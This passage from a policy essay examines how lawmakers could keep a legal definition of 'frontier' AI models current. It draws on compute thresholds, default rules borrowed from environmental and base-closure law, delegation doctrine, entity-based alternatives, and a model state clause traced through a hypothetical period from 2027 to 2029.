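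California legislators tried to get the same effect without a formula. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) describes a May 2024 version of SB 1047 that also covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The compute needed to reach that level would have fallen as training methods improved. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and legislators later replaced this test with the $100 million minimum cost.

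Kumar and Manning examine a relative threshold, which follows the largest training run. Every three months, for example, a regulator could look up the largest run so far and cover any new model whose training run is at least a tenth as large. As the last row of the table shows, the number of new models covered would stay fairly steady, which would help a regulator plan its staffing. The forecast is uncertain, with a 90% range of 7 to 35 models for 2028.

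The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a relative threshold of one-tenth that amount would now be 5 × 10^25, just low enough to include GPT-5. If one company then trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27. Another company about to release a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, although its model would be no safer than before. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because their legal duties would depend on their competitors' secret training runs.

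### What happens when a review is late

In 1984 Congress passed a hazardous waste law that specified what would happen if the EPA was late. If the agency missed its deadline to set treatment standards for a group of wastes, companies could no longer put untreated waste from that group in landfills. Some groups faced a milder restriction first, with a complete ban to follow in May 1990 if the EPA still had not set standards. Manufacturers and waste companies therefore needed the EPA to finish, unlike companies facing a late air-quality review. The EPA completed the last large batch of standards in May 1990.

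The default rule caused problems. The D.C. Circuit threw out parts of that last batch in 1992, and the EPA had to postpone some bans by up to two years because the country did not have enough treatment plants. An AI law could similarly lower the threshold to 10^25 whenever a review was late. Developers of ordinary models would then press for a prompt decision, but without one, the regulator could suddenly have more than a hundred models to oversee.

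A default rule can also end the duties altogether. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft House bill from June 2026, would require large developers to publish safety information and undergo audits. Those requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The expiry date would give supporters a reason to revisit the law on time, but opponents could end the requirements by stalling.

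Congress used another approach to close military bases. Members had protected the bases in their own districts for years, so a 1990 law had an independent commission review the Defense Department's proposals and produce a single list. If the President approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. All four lists produced under that law took effect. An expert panel could propose a compute threshold and rules for counting operations on the same terms, so legislators could not remove only the part that a local company disliked. But legislators can decline to repeat a process even when it works. Congress has not authorised another round of closures since 2005, despite repeated requests from the Defense Department.

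### Which way the threshold may move

American law forbids the Energy Department from weakening an efficiency standard for household appliances. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration raised the minimum efficiency of central air conditioners by 30%. The Bush administration tried to reduce the increase to 20%, but a federal appeals court in New York stopped it in 2004. This rule prevents the kind of reversal the EPA has attempted with its fine-particle limit. It suits appliances because there is seldom a good reason to relax their standards, since manufacturers usually get better at making efficient machines.

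A similar rule for AI would prevent officials from ever raising a compute threshold. The EU would have to keep its 10^25 threshold even if it covered 165 models by 2028, most of them far behind the frontier. Officials would also hesitate to lower a threshold if they could never undo the change. A better rule would let officials move the threshold in either direction but limit the size of each change, and would require them to show that they can still cover dangerous models before they raise it.

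### Choosing the experts and getting them data

One official should not be able to replace all the advisers at once, as EPA Administrators have done with the air-quality committee. Staggered terms would help, but only if the law also forbids dismissing members without good cause. Oldham's initiative proposed a commission of seven, with qualifications in fields such as AI safety and the economics of technological change. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the initiative would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees on AI companies. Much of that money was for investigations, audits and enforcement, so a panel that only reviewed a threshold should cost far less.

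How experts are paid affects their independence. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that under Illinois's law AI companies will hire and pay their own safety auditors, who will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. If companies paid fees into a public fund instead, they could not choose their reviewers. The draft federal bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. That could attract people who would otherwise work for developers. Panel members should have to give up any shares in AI companies, but a ban on everyone who has worked at one would exclude too many people who know how training runs are counted.

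The same bill would give licensed auditors access to company materials. A panel reviewing a threshold needs similar access to compute figures and test results. The panel could keep each company's figures confidential and publish totals, such as the number of models above each possible threshold. Outsiders would still have to trust the panel about the details.

Lawmakers also have to decide how binding the advice is. Requiring officials to respond to it achieves little if they choose advisers who agree with them, and making it fully binding would leave a policy choice to unelected specialists. The base-closure method is a reasonable compromise, because the experts' figure takes effect only if officials don't make their own decision.

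### Objections to letting an agency update the definition

Legislators often hesitate to give an agency this power. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) address three of the legislators' concerns in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.

| Concern | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Companies cannot plan because the definition may change suddenly | Reviews at regular intervals with a fixed procedure; advance notice and a chance to comment |
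| The agency may extend the law far beyond its original purpose | A clause stating the law's purpose; a list of the data and criteria the agency must consider |
| The agency may not know enough | A competent body with enough staff, data and outside experts, able to act between reviews |

The purpose clause is the most useful of these. Arnold and Bernardo suggest limiting updates to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" and models that substantially increase a named risk. This would prevent an agency from using a law on catastrophic risk to regulate ordinary chatbots. The second half of the clause also avoids a problem with California's and the EU's relative tests, because a dangerous model would still qualify after better ones appeared.

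Arnold and Bernardo would also let a model leave the regulated group, for example if it had been in use for months without adding to a particular risk. But some of the remedies conflict. Advance notice and public comments make changes more predictable but slower, and a narrow purpose clause could exclude a danger nobody foresaw.

They warned that legislators would leave updating out of California's AI laws unless someone championed it. That largely came true with SB 53 five months later. However, they were wrong to say that the final version of SB 1047 could be updated only for inflation.

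### Legal limits on handing over the decision

In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Bullock and colleagues explain that an agency can still define a term if Congress expressly tells it to. The ruling matters when Congress leaves a gap without saying who should fill it. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a guide for policymakers, overstates the ruling when it concludes that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

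In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a law on "small electric motors" covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court upheld the department in 2011 because the law was unclear and the department's reading was reasonable. Today a judge might choose whichever reading seemed better. An agency would have the same difficulty if Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who could update the definition.

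It is harder to decide how broadly to write the power. If Congress lets an agency change only the number of operations, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when compute stops being a useful one, much as the government struggled to replace MTOPS. A very broad power could be challenged under two other doctrines. Congress must give an agency some guiding principle when it delegates a decision, although the Supreme Court has only twice struck down laws for lacking one, both times in 1935. Courts also expect clear authorisation when an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an agency's definition of frontier AI could face both kinds of challenge. A clause that states its purpose and names the measures the agency may use is therefore safer in court and more predictable for companies.

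Even a lawful update can be slow, because federal agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider public comments, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that Congress should exempt AI licensing from both steps to keep up with progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a milder option, in which a change takes effect first and the agency collects comments afterwards. That seems reasonable for a limited change that the agency will review again within a year. State agencies follow their own states' rules on delegation.

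The EU's treaties let legislators delegate changes only to the "non-essential elements" of a law, and only to the Commission, so replacing compute altogether might need a new law. The EU's Court of Justice applied this limit in 2012, when it struck down rules on sea patrols because they gave border guards powers over people, which was a political choice for the legislature. A number from the EU's scientific panel could not take effect by default the way the American base-closure lists did. The Commission would have to adopt it, or legislators would have to write a default number into the act.

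### Regulating companies or measuring risk instead

Some critics think lawmakers should put less effort into updating compute thresholds and more into replacing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large AI developers as companies. Their sample test covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. Covered developers would have duties for their risky activities generally, not only for models above a certain size.

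Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming harder to define and less informative. Developers often restart a failed run from a saved copy, so a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts. If models keep learning while people use them, ordinary use could count as training. A large model might also invent a method that lets its developer train an equally dangerous successor below the threshold. Different states might resolve each of these questions in different but sensible ways.

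Many risks also come from a company's conduct, whatever the size of its models. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the security systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in daily management can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, can focus on each product because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

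Supporters of a spending test expect it to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models and legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. Companies would report on their work at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide which changes create a "new" model. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the test, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

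Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, would keep a definition of frontier models but base it on the abilities that make them dangerous. CAISI would develop the definition with industry and update it regularly. The law could then exempt a large, harmless model and cover a small, dangerous one. Measuring risk itself would be more precise still, but Bullock and colleagues note that risk is even harder to measure than ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Outside testing would only partly solve this problem.

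The case for company-wide duties is convincing, especially for security and internal use of AI. But someone would still have to review the $1 billion figure and decide which spending counts. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, the hardware cost of the largest run rises about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49). That is slower than the growth in compute, but fast enough to outdate a dollar threshold within a few years. The sample definition also refers to models that reason about as well as a typical person, which could eventually describe ordinary software.

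A spending test could also miss a small developer with a dangerous model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute combined with other measures for now. Maldonado's definition would cover more of these systems, but CAISI would have to keep replacing its tests and deciding how much danger is acceptable. Legislators could use a company test to assign security and governance duties, and a regularly reviewed model test to catch dangerous abilities that spread to smaller developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft federal bill already combines the two to some extent by adding a revenue test for "frontier developers".

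### A model clause over three years

A state legislature could put several of these choices together in a clause like this one:

1. The law covers models that could substantially help someone cause mass harm. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and of any released model that scores at least 60 out of 100 on the agency's tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons.
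2. Developers give an independent panel the compute figures and test results for every model above 10^25 operations.
3. The panel recommends a compute threshold and a test score by 1 October each year. It must also report within 60 days if more than 30 models are above the threshold, or if at least five models below it score 60 or more. If both happen at once, it must say whether compute is still a useful measure.
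4. The agency has 90 days to adopt the panel's recommendation or choose something else and explain why. It may replace compute with another measure. If it does nothing, the recommendation takes effect.
5. No change may raise or lower the compute threshold by more than a factor of ten. Newly covered developers have 90 days to comply.

Suppose the clause takes effect in January 2027, and the number of models follows Kumar and Manning's median forecast. At first 24 models are above 10^26. The count passes 30 in the spring, and the panel finds that most of these models score low on the danger tests. It recommends a threshold of 10^27, which the agency adopts in the autumn. By the end of the year 47 models are above 10^26, but only 10 are above 10^27. If two of the other 37 score at least 60, the law covers 12 of the 47.

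During 2028, developers release four more models that score at least 60, each trained with 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations. The law covers them because of their scores, but only after release, which is too late if anyone can download them. In October the panel recommends lowering the threshold to just under 2 × 10^26 so that developers of similar models have duties before release. Companies lobby against the change and the agency makes no decision. The lower threshold takes effect at the end of December anyway, and the companies have until the end of March 2029 to comply.

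By the summer of 2029, more than 30 models are above the new threshold, many of them harmless, while five models trained with about 5 × 10^25 operations score over 60. Raising the threshold would leave out more of the dangerous models, and lowering it would bring in more harmless ones. The panel therefore recommends using the test scores to decide who has the main safety duties, and keeping the compute threshold only to require early notice of large training runs. The agency has 90 days to accept this or publish a better idea.
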